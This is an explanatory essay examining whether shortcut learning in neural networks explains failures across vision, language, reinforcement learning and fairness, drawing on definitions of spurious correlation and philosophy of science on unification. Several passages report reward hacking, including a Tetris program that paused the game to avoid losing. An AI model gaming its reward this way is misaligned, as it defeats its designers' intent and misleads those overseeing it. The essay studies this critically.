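# Does shortcut learning explain failures across vision, language and reinforcement learning?

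## Shortcut learning and the claim that it explains many failures

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system learns an easy rule that works on its training data instead of the rule its designers wanted. The problem appears only when conditions change. In one well-known medical case, a neural network detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could score reasonably well while learning very little about the signs of pneumonia.

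By 2020 researchers had collected many such failures, mostly in separate subfields and under different names. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) proposed that many of them are symptoms of a single problem.

### Training, rules and tests

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. To train a classifier, engineers give it examples labeled with the right answers (the training data) and measure its errors with a formula called the loss function. An optimization procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The trained network follows a decision rule, a fixed way of getting from an input to an output. Nobody writes this rule by hand, and the engineers usually don't know which features it uses. Features are properties of the input, such as an outline, a patch of texture or the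 presence of a certain word.

The standard check is to split the available examples at random, train on one part and test on the other. This is called an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test because both parts come from the same distribution. It can detect a network that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer throughout the collection, since that feature is present in the test part too. Detecting such a network requires an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses data from a different distribution, such as scans from a new hospital.

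### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues showed the difference with a toy example, using images of a star or a moon on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Half of the 4,000 training images showed stars, always in the top-right or bottom-left quarter, and half showed moons, always in the top-left or bottom-right. They trained a fully connected network on these images, meaning one in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. It classified all the training images correctly and did very well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes could appear anywhere, its accuracy on 2,000 images fell to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

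The network had learned position instead of shape. A rule based only on position should score about half on the last test, since a randomly placed shape lands in one of its old quarters about half the time. Position and shape both fit all 4,000 training images, and shape is the obvious choice only to people. Position is also very easy for this kind of network to compute. It only has to add up the bright pixels in two quarters, subtract those in the other two, and check the sign.

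A second network, trained on the same images, scored 100% both in training and with the positions randomized. It was a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. This one then averaged the filters' responses, which removed most information about location.

Geirhos and colleagues use the example to develop a taxonomy of decision rules, arranged as nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. Within it are the rules that fit the training data, and within those are the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. Innermost is the intended solution, which also works on the relevant OOD tests. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails OOD where the intended solution succeeds. Here is how five rules for the toy task would fare, inferred from how the images are built.

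| Rule | Training images | New images, same layout | Shapes anywhere | Shapes of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Look up the memorized training image | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Which quarter the shape is in | works | works | fails | works |
| Number of white pixels (moons are smaller) | works | works | works | fails |
| Shape | works | works | works | works |

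The two shortcuts in the table fail different tests. An OOD test exposes only the shortcuts that its particular change disturbs. The convolutional network's perfect score therefore rules out reliance on position but doesn't establish that the network learned shape. A network that counted white pixels would also have passed every test that Geirhos and colleagues report giving the convolutional network.

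The taxonomy also depends on someone's intentions. They write that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and for hard problems people mostly can't write that rule down, which is part of why they need machine learning. Researchers still dispute how best to define a shortcut.

A network can fail an OOD test and still have generalized. Image classifiers, for example, label certain abstract patterns of curves "guitar" with high confidence. They never saw such patterns in training, so they are generalizing broadly. Geirhos and colleagues describe the fault as generalizing in a direction nobody intended.

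### Two sources of shortcuts

On their account, a shortcut requires an opportunity in the data. Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow" in most photograph collections, and a classifier that relies on grass fails when the cow is on a beach. In the reverse error, a network captioned a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Many of these opportunities reflect real regularities in the world, so collecting more photographs of the same sort rarely removes them.

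The other source is the way a network combines features into a rule. A classifier only has to tell the categories apart, so any feature that does so reliably on the training data is enough. Training doesn't require the network to learn what a typical cat looks like or how its fur, ears and outline belong together. When a picture combines the outline of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, standard image classifiers label it an elephant. Texture is a good clue to what an object is, but these classifiers mistakenly treat it as sufficient and ignore shape.

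The star-and-moon networks show why the account needs both parts. They were trained on the same data, so both had the opportunity to learn the shortcut, but only one learned it. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such differences to inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that make some rules easier to learn than others. They trace it to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimization procedure. In 2020 they could offer only a few hypotheses about what exactly makes a feature easy to learn.

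### What the claim says

In the journal version, published that November, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) set out to show that many failures in deep learning (learning with networks of many layers) "can be seen as different symptoms of the same underlying problem". They assert that the failures are connected because the networks follow unintended shortcut strategies. The claim covers "many" failures rather than all of them, and "can be seen as" is weaker than "are". The preprint's discussion of the four areas it covers contains more hedges.

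In computer vision, the list includes classifiers that fail when someone shifts an image by a few pixels, rotates the object, adds a little noise or swaps the background. It also includes adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. According to the preprint, these can "at least partly" be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning.

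The main example from language is BERT, a language model widely used at the time. On a set of written arguments, a model could pick the right line of reasoning more often than chance just by spotting the word "not". When researchers removed such cues from the data, BERT's performance dropped to chance.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and after each action receives a reward, a single number indicating how well it is doing. It has no right answers to copy. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes as π(u | x), a mapping from the state x to the action u. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. Designers therefore have to express what they want as a reward, and they often do it badly. One program meant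 to play Tetris learned to pause the game so that it could never lose. Geirhos and colleagues classify such behavior, known as reward hacking, as exploiting shortcuts in the reward function. They also count the gap between robots' performance in simulation and in the real world as shortcut learning, because a policy can adapt to quirks of the simulator.

The last area is fairness. Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from past human decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. The preprint links "some—but not all" problems of unfair algorithmic decisions to shortcut learning.

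The academic paper's claim is fairly modest, but it tends to get stronger when retold. In *Shortcuts*, an article for a wider audience in The Gradient, three of the same researchers wrote that adversarial examples, biased models, poor transfer to new domains and errors after small changes to the input "can all be understood as instances of the same underlying phenomenon". The article omits the paper's qualifiers "partly" and "not all". Anyone testing the hypothesis should first decide which version to test, because a single adversarial example that doesn't involve a shortcut would refute the popular version but not the academic one.

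### Horses, rats and students

Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that shortcut learning may be common to learning systems in general, including animals. A famous example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that when the horse was shown written numerals, it tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the answer, and in 8% of 49 trials if the questioner did not. When Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders, it was right 89% of the time with the questioner in view and 6% with the questioner out of view. The horse wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't explain the drop. It was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the correct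 number.

In the terms above, Hans's ordinary performances were i.i.d. tests, since he could nearly always see a questioner who knew the answer. Pfungst ran the OOD test. He also identified the cue and checked that deliberate head movements could control the tapping, which is more than an OOD test usually involves.

The other animal story is weaker as evidence and is best used only as an illustration. Rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, which was odd because their colour vision is crude. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, which the researcher Nicholas Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019.

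The human parallel to shortcut learning is surface learning, the habit of memorizing facts for an exam without much understanding. In *The influence of assessment method on students' learning approaches*, Scouller (1998) gave questionnaires to 206 second-year education students who faced both a multiple-choice exam and an essay in the same course. Students were more likely to report surface approaches for the exam, and those who used deeper strategies for it tended to do worse. On the essay, students who used surface strategies tended to get poorer marks. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that surface learning "helps rather than hurts" on multiple-choice exams, which is a causal claim, but Scouller reports only an association. The pattern still resembles shortcut learning, in that a strategy suited to one kind of test does badly on another.

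### One phenomenon or one name?

Geirhos and colleagues presented shortcut learning as the common thread among covariate shift, anti-causal learning, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, all terms in use before 2020. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, still call the field "terminologically fractured", with communities that pursue the same goal but seldom cite one another.

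The term has also spread to new areas. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reinterprets reward hacking as shortcut learning inside reward models, the networks that learn from people's preferences to score another system's output. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the term to robot policies, and its definition requires a shortcut to be easier to learn than the intended rule. The 2020 taxonomy doesn't require this, but treats ease as part of the explanation. Researchers have yet to agree on a formal definition of a shortcut feature, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*.

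The wide use of a term is weak evidence that the things it describes have much in common. The pneumonia network did well until it was tested at different hospitals. The Tetris program, however, was already defeating its designer's purpose during training by pausing the game, and it's not obvious that the star-and-moon taxonomy has a place for a failure like this. The preprint opens by comparing shortcut learning to Newton's law of gravitation, which explained the tides, the Earth's orbit and falling objects, but the journal version omits the comparison. It sets a demanding standard, because Newton identified a common cause and a way to calculate its effects, which is much harder than finding a family resemblance. It remains unclear whether the X-ray classifier, the Tetris program and the hiring tool fail for the same reason or whether one name covers several different kinds of failure.

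## What makes a learned rule a shortcut

Whether shortcut learning is one problem or several depends on how a shortcut is defined, and researchers use at least three definitions. The first is based on how a rule performs on i.i.d. and OOD tests. Under the second, a rule is a shortcut if it relies on an association that isn't causal, or that changes when someone intervenes. Under the third, a network takes a shortcut when it relies on an easy feature more than an optimal classifier would. The definitions largely overlap, but they classify some ordinary cases differently, including the stars and moons.

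### Definition by outcome

The taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues defines a shortcut by outcome. Anyone with two test sets can apply this definition without knowing how the network works internally, but whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on the choice of the second test set.

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) offers a good test case. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness therefore carries information about the tide (tides are largest around the full moon and the new moon), although neither affects the other. A model that predicted the size of the tide from the brightness of the night would pass an i.i.d. test and would probably still work next year. It would fail at a newly floodlit harbor, while a model that used the phase of the moon would not. Judged by outcome, the rule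 is a shortcut if the harbor is among the conditions that matter, and otherwise it is a decent way to predict tides.

Bell and Wang point out that no rule can work on every possible distribution, because the correlation behind it won't hold on some of them. If a rule had to work on all of them, every correlation would be spurious. Researchers therefore have to choose which conditions matter, but Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely specify them. Even requiring a rule to work under "natural" changes is vague, since an image classifier might work on photographs from another city but fail on photographs from another continent.

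### Definition by cause

Statisticians usually use "spurious correlation" in a simpler sense, to mean a correlation that isn't causal. On a popular view, X causes Y if changing X would also change Y. Adding brightness with floodlights wouldn't change the tides, so the correlation between brightness and tides is spurious. Bell and Wang agree, but add that the correlation reflects a stable natural phenomenon and could be useful. Defining every non-causal rule as a shortcut would therefore include rules that work well.

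Image recognition is a problem for any definition that counts a rule as a shortcut whenever it relies on something other than a cause of the label. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) gives the example of a person writing the digit 7, whose intention to write a 7 causes the hand movement that produces the image. The label is the cause and the image is the effect, so a classifier that reads the digit infers the cause from its effect. Under that definition, recognizing a 7 by its shape would be a shortcut. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argued that the direction of prediction affects which tasks are hard, and *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) holds that most machine-learning tasks run from effect to cause.

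*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also sets out the opposite view, that images cause labels. A person who labels photographs looks at the picture first. On this view the causal definition works, because repainting the grass wouldn't change the label "cow" but replacing the cow with a horse would. But then whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which causal account one gives of the same photographs.

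A more careful version requires an association to be stable rather than causal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious if we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. If cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures in one collection and in a different share of another, the background is unreliable. The shape of a 7 passes this test because it goes with the label no matter who writes it. The brightness of the night also passes, as long as nobody installs floodlights. This definition is close to common usage. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls features spurious because their correlations with the labels tend to change when real-world data shift.

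Stable features and causal features can differ in practice too. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education. For each task, they identified the features that most clearly cause the target. For diabetes, these included education and past smoking, while high blood pressure counted as an effect of the disease. They trained models in some domains and tested them in others. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate in the new domain than models restricted to causes. Adding effects of the target to the causal features also helped.

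*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three of these datasets. Many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relationships with the target, which suggests that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified them or that unmeasured factors were interfering. Many non-causal features had barely shifted. Machlanski and colleagues then generated artificial data in which they controlled the shift. The model with all features performed better when the non-causal relationships stayed the same, and the causal model performed better when they reversed sign. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory either, only whether real datasets meet its assumptions. A feature that isn't a cause deserves suspicion, but whether a rule that uses it will fail depends on what changes and by how much.

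*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition along these lines. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and sets two conditions, where y is the target:

- In training, the spurious part and y are dependent, given the core part.
- In deployment, the spurious part and y are independent, given the core part.

Under this definition, the spurious part adds information about the answer during training but none afterwards, and shortcut learning means relying on that part. The definition is precise and requires no causal diagram, but it excludes the stars and moons, the standard toy example of a shortcut. In that example the shape settles the answer completely, so once the shape is known, the position adds nothing even in training, and the first condition fails. The definition fits tasks in which the core feature leaves some doubt about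 the answer, as it does in most medical data, but needs amending for other tasks.

### Definition by learning preference

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) begins with the question of how much a classifier should use an easy feature. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, from its availability, how easily a network can extract and use it. A shortcut is a feature that is more available but less predictive than another.

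They generate each training example from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut feature and one for the core feature, and so they control how predictive and how available each is. The two numbers correlate, which means that even an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some degree. For data of this kind a standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, finds the ideal classifier exactly. Hermann and colleagues then define

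shortcut bias = (the model's reliance) − (the optimal classifier's reliance).

Reliance is how closely a classifier's answers follow the shortcut feature minus how closely they follow the core feature, measured over 900 combinations of the two. Both reliance and bias run from −1 to 1, and one network had a bias of 0.53. When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. If the gap in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive.

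This definition works well for the tides example. If the brightness of the night is a model's only input, the optimal classifier also relies on brightness, so the bias is zero. The definition also works for the shape of a digit, because it doesn't require deciding whether the shape is a cause or an effect.

Comparing a network with an optimal classifier works less well in other cases. In the X-ray case, the hospital did help to predict pneumonia in the training data, so an optimal classifier for those data would have used it. A network that relied on the hospital to the same degree would have no shortcut bias but would still do badly at a new hospital. With the stars and moons, a rule based on position alone is optimal on the training images, and so is a rule based on shape, so there is no single optimal level of reliance to compare the network with. Hermann and colleagues avoid this problem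 because both of their features are noisy.

The preference definition therefore describes a tendency of the learner, while the outcome definition describes how well a rule works in a particular setting. Either the tendency or the failure can occur without the other. This separation helps test the larger hypothesis, because it could turn out to be false that networks that over-rely on available features fail when those features stop being reliable.

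### The designer's intention

Someone still has to decide which feature is the core one, because that depends on the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation between a feature and the target as spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The paper's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The water in the background is a spurious feature if the aim is to classify the bird by its characteristics, but if the aim is to classify the same photographs by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's own features are spurious.

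The same survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that come from sampling. Waterbirds, for example, do spend more time near water. But if only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, better sampling would remove that correlation. People can usually agree that the signature is irrelevant, whereas deciding whether the water is relevant requires some knowledge of what the classifier is for.

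Once the designers have fixed a network's purpose, whether it relies on the background is a factual question. But researchers have different purposes in mind, often without stating them, which makes a unifying theory difficult. To study this, Bell and Wang searched a database for papers with the terms "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and drew 200 of the 713 results at random. After removing irrelevant papers (some were about "shortcut connections", a part of certain networks) and low-quality preprints, they kept 49 and added 16 frequently cited works. Both read and coded all 65 papers independently before agreeing on a set of themes. They found that researchers call a correlation spurious on four grounds.

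- **Relevance.** The correlation has nothing to do with the task. Flowers often appear in photographs of insects, for example, but aren't part of an insect. Bell and Wang object that the available labels often determine what is relevant. Their example is a photograph of a person proudly holding a fish, which the image collection ImageNet files under "tench", a kind of fish. ImageNet has no label for "angler", so only the fish counts.
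- **Generalizability.** The correlation doesn't hold on new data, which raises the question of which new data.
- **Human-likeness.** A person wouldn't use the correlation for the same task. This assumes a settled account of how people do the task, and psychologists have found substantial differences in visual perception between societies. It also sits badly with hopes for systems that outperform doctors. Geirhos and colleagues concede that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human decisions.
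- **Harmfulness.** Using the correlation hurts someone or treats groups unequally.

These can conflict. Many minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so a mention of such a group is a stable sign that a post is abusive. A filter that uses this sign may generalize well and still remove harmless posts by the people it was meant to protect. Amazon's hiring tool may be a similar case. If past recruiters preferred men and future ones do too, a model that predicts their decisions from gender will keep passing its tests. The fault is in treating those decisions as correct, and no OOD test scored against the same kind of decisions would expose it.

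Bell and Wang's sample records how researchers justify calling a correlation "spurious", not how the models behave, so it can't establish which justification is best. Still, it means that papers about "spurious correlations" aren't necessarily all evidence for one phenomenon.

### Are single words always spurious?

Language researchers have tried to avoid these judgments with a blanket rule. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose that in tasks requiring an understanding of language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. They call a task a competency problem if no feature on its own gives any information about the label. With two labels, each word should appear with each label half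 the time.

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to explain why single words predict labels in real datasets. Suppose someone collects reviews from a balanced source, where half of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive, but discards each negative review containing "amazing" with probability r. The share of the remaining "amazing" reviews that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), which is one half with no discarding and two thirds when r = 0.5. Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves this share unchanged and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

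They turned this into a statistical test and applied it to SNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, a very large number were associated with a particular label, including "for", "to", "there" and "near". Models picked up these associations. When shown only a single word, a model trained on SNLI gave the associated label a higher probability when the association was strong than when it was weak, by 14.7 percentage points for "follows" and 12.5 for "contradicts". On another dataset, with a different model, the difference was only 2.2 points.

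This approach is appealing because it identifies suspect features from the data alone. But it makes almost every word suspect. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that using "amazing" is sensible if the aim is just to classify film reviews accurately. The word is a distraction only if the aim is to build a machine that understands language.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examined the proposal using sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. The blanket rule treats the two words the same way. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein instead proposes checking whether the label would stay the same if only that word changed. If it would, and the word still correlates with the label, the correlation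 is spurious in the causal sense. Such a correlation is also likely to break, because another group of reviewers might dislike pizza but is unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult.

Eisenstein also shows that a word can matter without correlating with the label. Suppose half of all positive reviews use phrases like "was great" and half use phrases like "wasn't disappointing", while negative reviews are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". Then neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either one reverses it. The blanket rule requires this exact balance, which would be extremely rare in a language with a realistic grammar. A correlation between a word and a label is thus necessary for a spurious correlation in the causal sense, but far from sufficient.

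Neither approach explains why researchers worry so much about "not", the word BERT exploited. In Eisenstein's example, negation and adjectives both affect the sentiment and usually correlate with it, so singling out negation requires some further principle. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the particular task, and the pizza example strongly supports this.

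### The circularity objection

The definition by outcome invites an objection that would make the unifying hypothesis empty. It runs as follows:

1. A network has learned a shortcut if its rule passes the i.i.d. test and fails an OOD test that the intended rule would pass.
2. The OOD failures that need explaining are those in which a network passes the i.i.d. test and fails an OOD test that the intended rule would pass.
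3. So every one of these failures is a case of shortcut learning, by definition.
4. A statement that is true by definition can't explain why something happens, because no observation could count against it.
5. So "shortcuts explain OOD failure" explains nothing.

The first premise is a fair reading of the taxonomy. The second is a little too narrow, since Geirhos and colleagues also want to cover cases like the Tetris program, which went wrong during training. The definition does exclude networks that merely memorized their examples and networks that fail on a test with no right answers, such as classifying white noise. Still, the argument holds for the central cases. Someone who observes that a classifier fails on beach photographs and concludes that it "learned a shortcut" has only redescribed the failure.

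A more mathematical definition doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues call a feature a shortcut, roughly, if the model tends to separate pairs of examples that differ only in that feature and to group together pairs that differ only in the core feature. They prove that some shortcut feature exists whenever a core feature exists and the model's accuracy is above zero but below 100%. They take this to suggest that models almost inevitably risk learning shortcuts.

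The definition of a shortcut feature seems too generous, because it can include the model's own output. The model separates two examples of the same class whenever it gives them different answers, and it groups two examples of different classes together whenever it gives them the same answer. Its output therefore qualifies as a shortcut feature, with the maximum possible bias of 1, unless it gives every example the same answer. Explaining the model's errors by this feature is circular, because the feature consists of the answers being explained.

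The choice of tests adds a separate problem. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that a good OOD test have a clear distribution shift, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for most current models. This is sensible because time is limited and many conceivable tests are uninteresting. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) likewise requires that a model with standard training fail on a valid benchmark, which makes sense for comparing remedies. But networks will fail often on tests chosen this way, and the number of failures can't show how often networks learn shortcuts, because tests that networks passed were less likely to be chosen.

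The best reply to the circularity objection is to name the feature and establish how available it is before looking at the failure, so that the hypothesis leads to a prediction that could prove false. Hermann and colleagues do this by setting the features' predictivity and availability when they generate the data, then training a network and seeing which feature it relies on more.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* runs a similar test on robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, each task comes with its own irrelevant visual cue, so a policy could follow the cue and ignore the instruction. The test pairs the instruction for task A with the cue for task B and measures the share of episodes in which the robot attempts task B. A robot that drops the object or wanders off has also failed, but without following the cue. If most failures were of that kind, the shortcut explanation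 would be wrong for this robot, even though the policy had passed its i.i.d. test and failed OOD.

The reply depends on having a measure of availability that works outside artificial data, and so far such measures miss some shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) applies one to 500 training images from Waterbirds, a dataset built around the bird-and-background problem. The measure correctly rated one shortcut as more available than the true label, but it missed a second, which the network learned more slowly and which scored below the true label. Measured availability also rose with the shortcut's correlation with the true label, so the measure didn't fully separate how easy a feature is to learn from how predictive it is. A researcher using it could predict some failures in advance but could explain others only after they happened.

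## What it takes for one explanation to unify many failures

A hypothesis that explains failures only after they happen may still be a good way to classify them, but it falls well short of Newton's law of gravitation, the example that opens the preprint by Geirhos and colleagues. They claim that many failures of neural networks, like the tides and the planets' orbits, are "not independent phenomena". Philosophers of science have tried to work out what such a claim means, often using Newton as their main example.

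### Newton's standard

The Victorian scholar William Whewell, in *The Inductive Epoch of Newton*, broke the theory of gravitation into five propositions. The first two concern the sun's pull on the planets, which weakens with the square of the distance. The third adds that the earth pulls on the moon with the same force that makes a stone fall, so the two motions share a cause and are not merely similar. Whewell also admired Newton for calculating the size of effects such as the tides, including some that nobody had yet observed. Taken literally, then, the comparison commits Geirhos and colleagues to claiming that the failures have a single cause, that their severity can be calculated, and that the explanation also works for cases nobody has studied.

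Whewell thought success on new kinds of cases was especially strong evidence for a hypothesis. In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1847) he used the term "consilience of inductions" for cases where a hypothesis adjusted to fit one class of facts also fits a different class. He believed that no accident could produce such a coincidence, so the hypothesis had to be true. That was too confident, since Newton's law of gravitation passed this test and Einstein's theory later replaced it, but the coincidence still needs an explanation.

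Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), gives an example from Newton's own argument. Suppose that a single force pulls all the planets toward the sun and varies as the distance r raised to some power λ. Two separate sets of observations determine λ. First, a planet's period T grows as r^(3/2). The acceleration of a body on a circular orbit is proportional to r/T², which here equals r/r³, so λ is −2. Second, if the far point of a nearly circular orbit advances by p degrees with each revolution, then

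λ = 1/(p/360 + 1)² − 3.

The far points hardly move, so p is about 0 and λ is again −2. A drift of just one degree per revolution would have given −2.0055, which would conflict with the first result. The first method compares different planets and the second follows a single planet, so without the hypothesis of a common force we would have no reason to expect them to agree.

### Fewer facts or fewer patterns

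*Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (Friedman, 1974) proposed that science explains by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. Physicists once had to accept several unrelated facts about gases, including how their pressure varies with volume and temperature, how fast they diffuse and how much heat it takes to warm them. The kinetic theory derives all of these from the premise that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can derive the orbits of the planets and the fall of stones from the same laws. They still have to accept the laws of mechanics, but these replace many separate facts.

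Nobody fully understands why networks find some features easier to learn than others, but on Friedman's account this is no objection to the shortcut hypothesis. An unexplained fact can still explain others, as long as it reduces the total number of facts we have to accept without explanation.

Counting facts is difficult, though, because someone could join the law of gas diffusion to the laws of planetary motion with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman counts two statements as independent if there are sufficient grounds for accepting one that aren't also sufficient for accepting the other. The joined law still counts as separate laws under this definition, because each part has its own evidence. Friedman admitted to having little to say about what makes grounds separate, and other philosophers found technical faults in the definition, but it is still a helpful check. For example,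 one could say that the X-ray classifier, the Tetris program and Amazon's hiring tool all learned shortcuts. If the only grounds for each part come from studying that one system, the statement is three facts joined by "and".

Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), measures unification by patterns of argument. A pattern is a derivation with blanks, plus instructions for filling them in. In Mendel's pattern for heredity, the blanks stand for variants of a gene, visible traits and the members of a family tree. A geneticist who fills them in can derive which traits to expect in the offspring. A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has more stringent patterns, whose blanks are harder to fill.

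Stringency is meant to solve a problem that Kitcher had raised in 1981, spurious unification. Consider the pattern "X, therefore X", where X can be any accepted statement. This single pattern yields every conclusion in science and explains none of them, because anything can go in the blank. The shortcut hypothesis risks a milder version of the same fault. As a pattern, it might look like this:

1. In the training data of network N, feature F went with the right answer.
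2. N came to rely on F.
3. In the new conditions, F no longer goes with the right answer.
4. Therefore, N fails in the new conditions.

The pattern fits the cow, X-ray and job application cases. But if F can be any property of the input, and the failure is the only evidence for line 2, researchers can nearly always find a suitable F afterwards. They could make the pattern stricter by choosing in advance a measure of how easy features are, and deriving line 2 from the measurements. The pattern would then yield fewer conclusions, and some could turn out to be false.

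Kitcher also rules out using a pattern of explanation selectively. Anyone who uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars has to accept what it implies for Venus. Likewise, anyone who says a network relied on grass because grass is easy to detect has to apply the same reasoning to networks that learned the intended rule even though an easy feature was available.

*The unifying power of scientific theories* (Blanco, Ginnobili and Lorenzano, 2019) objects that the demand for stringency fits badly with real unifying theories, whose applications vary widely. The objection matters for shortcut learning because images, sentences and rewards have little in common on the surface. Kitcher's account of genetics suggests a compromise. Mendel's pattern works only for traits that depend on one gene with two variants, one of them fully dominant, and geneticists later refined it to cover harder cases. A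 theory of shortcuts could also start with a narrow pattern that works and extend it.

Even a stringent pattern may not explain anything. Given the position of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, or the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argues that unifying power alone can't account for this asymmetry. Kitcher thinks it can, and holds that judgments about causes ultimately rest on which patterns unify best. Similarly, a researcher can infer from a network's failure on beach photographs that it relied on grass, but the failure isn't why it relied on grass.

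### One fact as evidence about another

Myrvold defines unification in terms of probability. A hypothesis unifies two facts if, supposing it is true, learning one gives information about the other. Mars, for example, has a period of 1.88 years and appears from the earth to reverse direction about every 2.14 years. If the earth and Mars both circle the sun, the reversals happen when the earth overtakes Mars, so the first number determines the second: 1/(1 − 1/1.88) ≈ 2.14. In a bare earth-centered system, the two numbers are independent. Ptolemy's full system linked them only by adding the link as an extra condition.

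Myrvold measures how much fact A bears on fact B in bits:

I(A, B) = log₂ [Pr(B given A) / Pr(B)]

Let I be a measure of how much A changes the probability of B, so that I is zero if A makes no difference. The degree to which a hypothesis unifies A and B is the value of I assuming the hypothesis, minus its value without that assumption.

Here is how this could work for shortcuts, with invented numbers. Suppose 100 features, such as the position of an item, can occur in both images and text. In image tasks, 50 of them are easy for networks to learn and 50 are hard. Researchers then build a language task for each feature, in which the feature predicts the right answer in training but not in the test, and record whether a network fails. The table gives the failures to expect under each of two hypotheses.

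| Hypothesis | Failures among the 50 easy features | Failures among the 50 hard features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule covers images and language | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| The failures are unrelated | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The expected total is 40 under both hypotheses, so a list of language failures, however long, doesn't favor either one. But suppose a researcher who considers them equally likely picks a feature at random and finds that it was easy in images and led to a failure in language. An easy feature has a 60% chance of leading to a failure under the first hypothesis and a 40% chance under the second, so the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 60%.

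If one rule covers both domains, learning that a feature is easy raises the chance of failure from 40% to 60%, an increase of log₂(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.58 bits. For a researcher who is still undecided, it raises the chance only to 50%, an increase of log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.32 bits. The difference of 0.26 bits is the degree of unification. It also equals the support that the two facts together give the hypothesis, log₂(0.6/0.5), although neither fact supports it alone. Myrvold proves that, in general, the support from two facts together is the sum of their separate supports plus the degree of unification.

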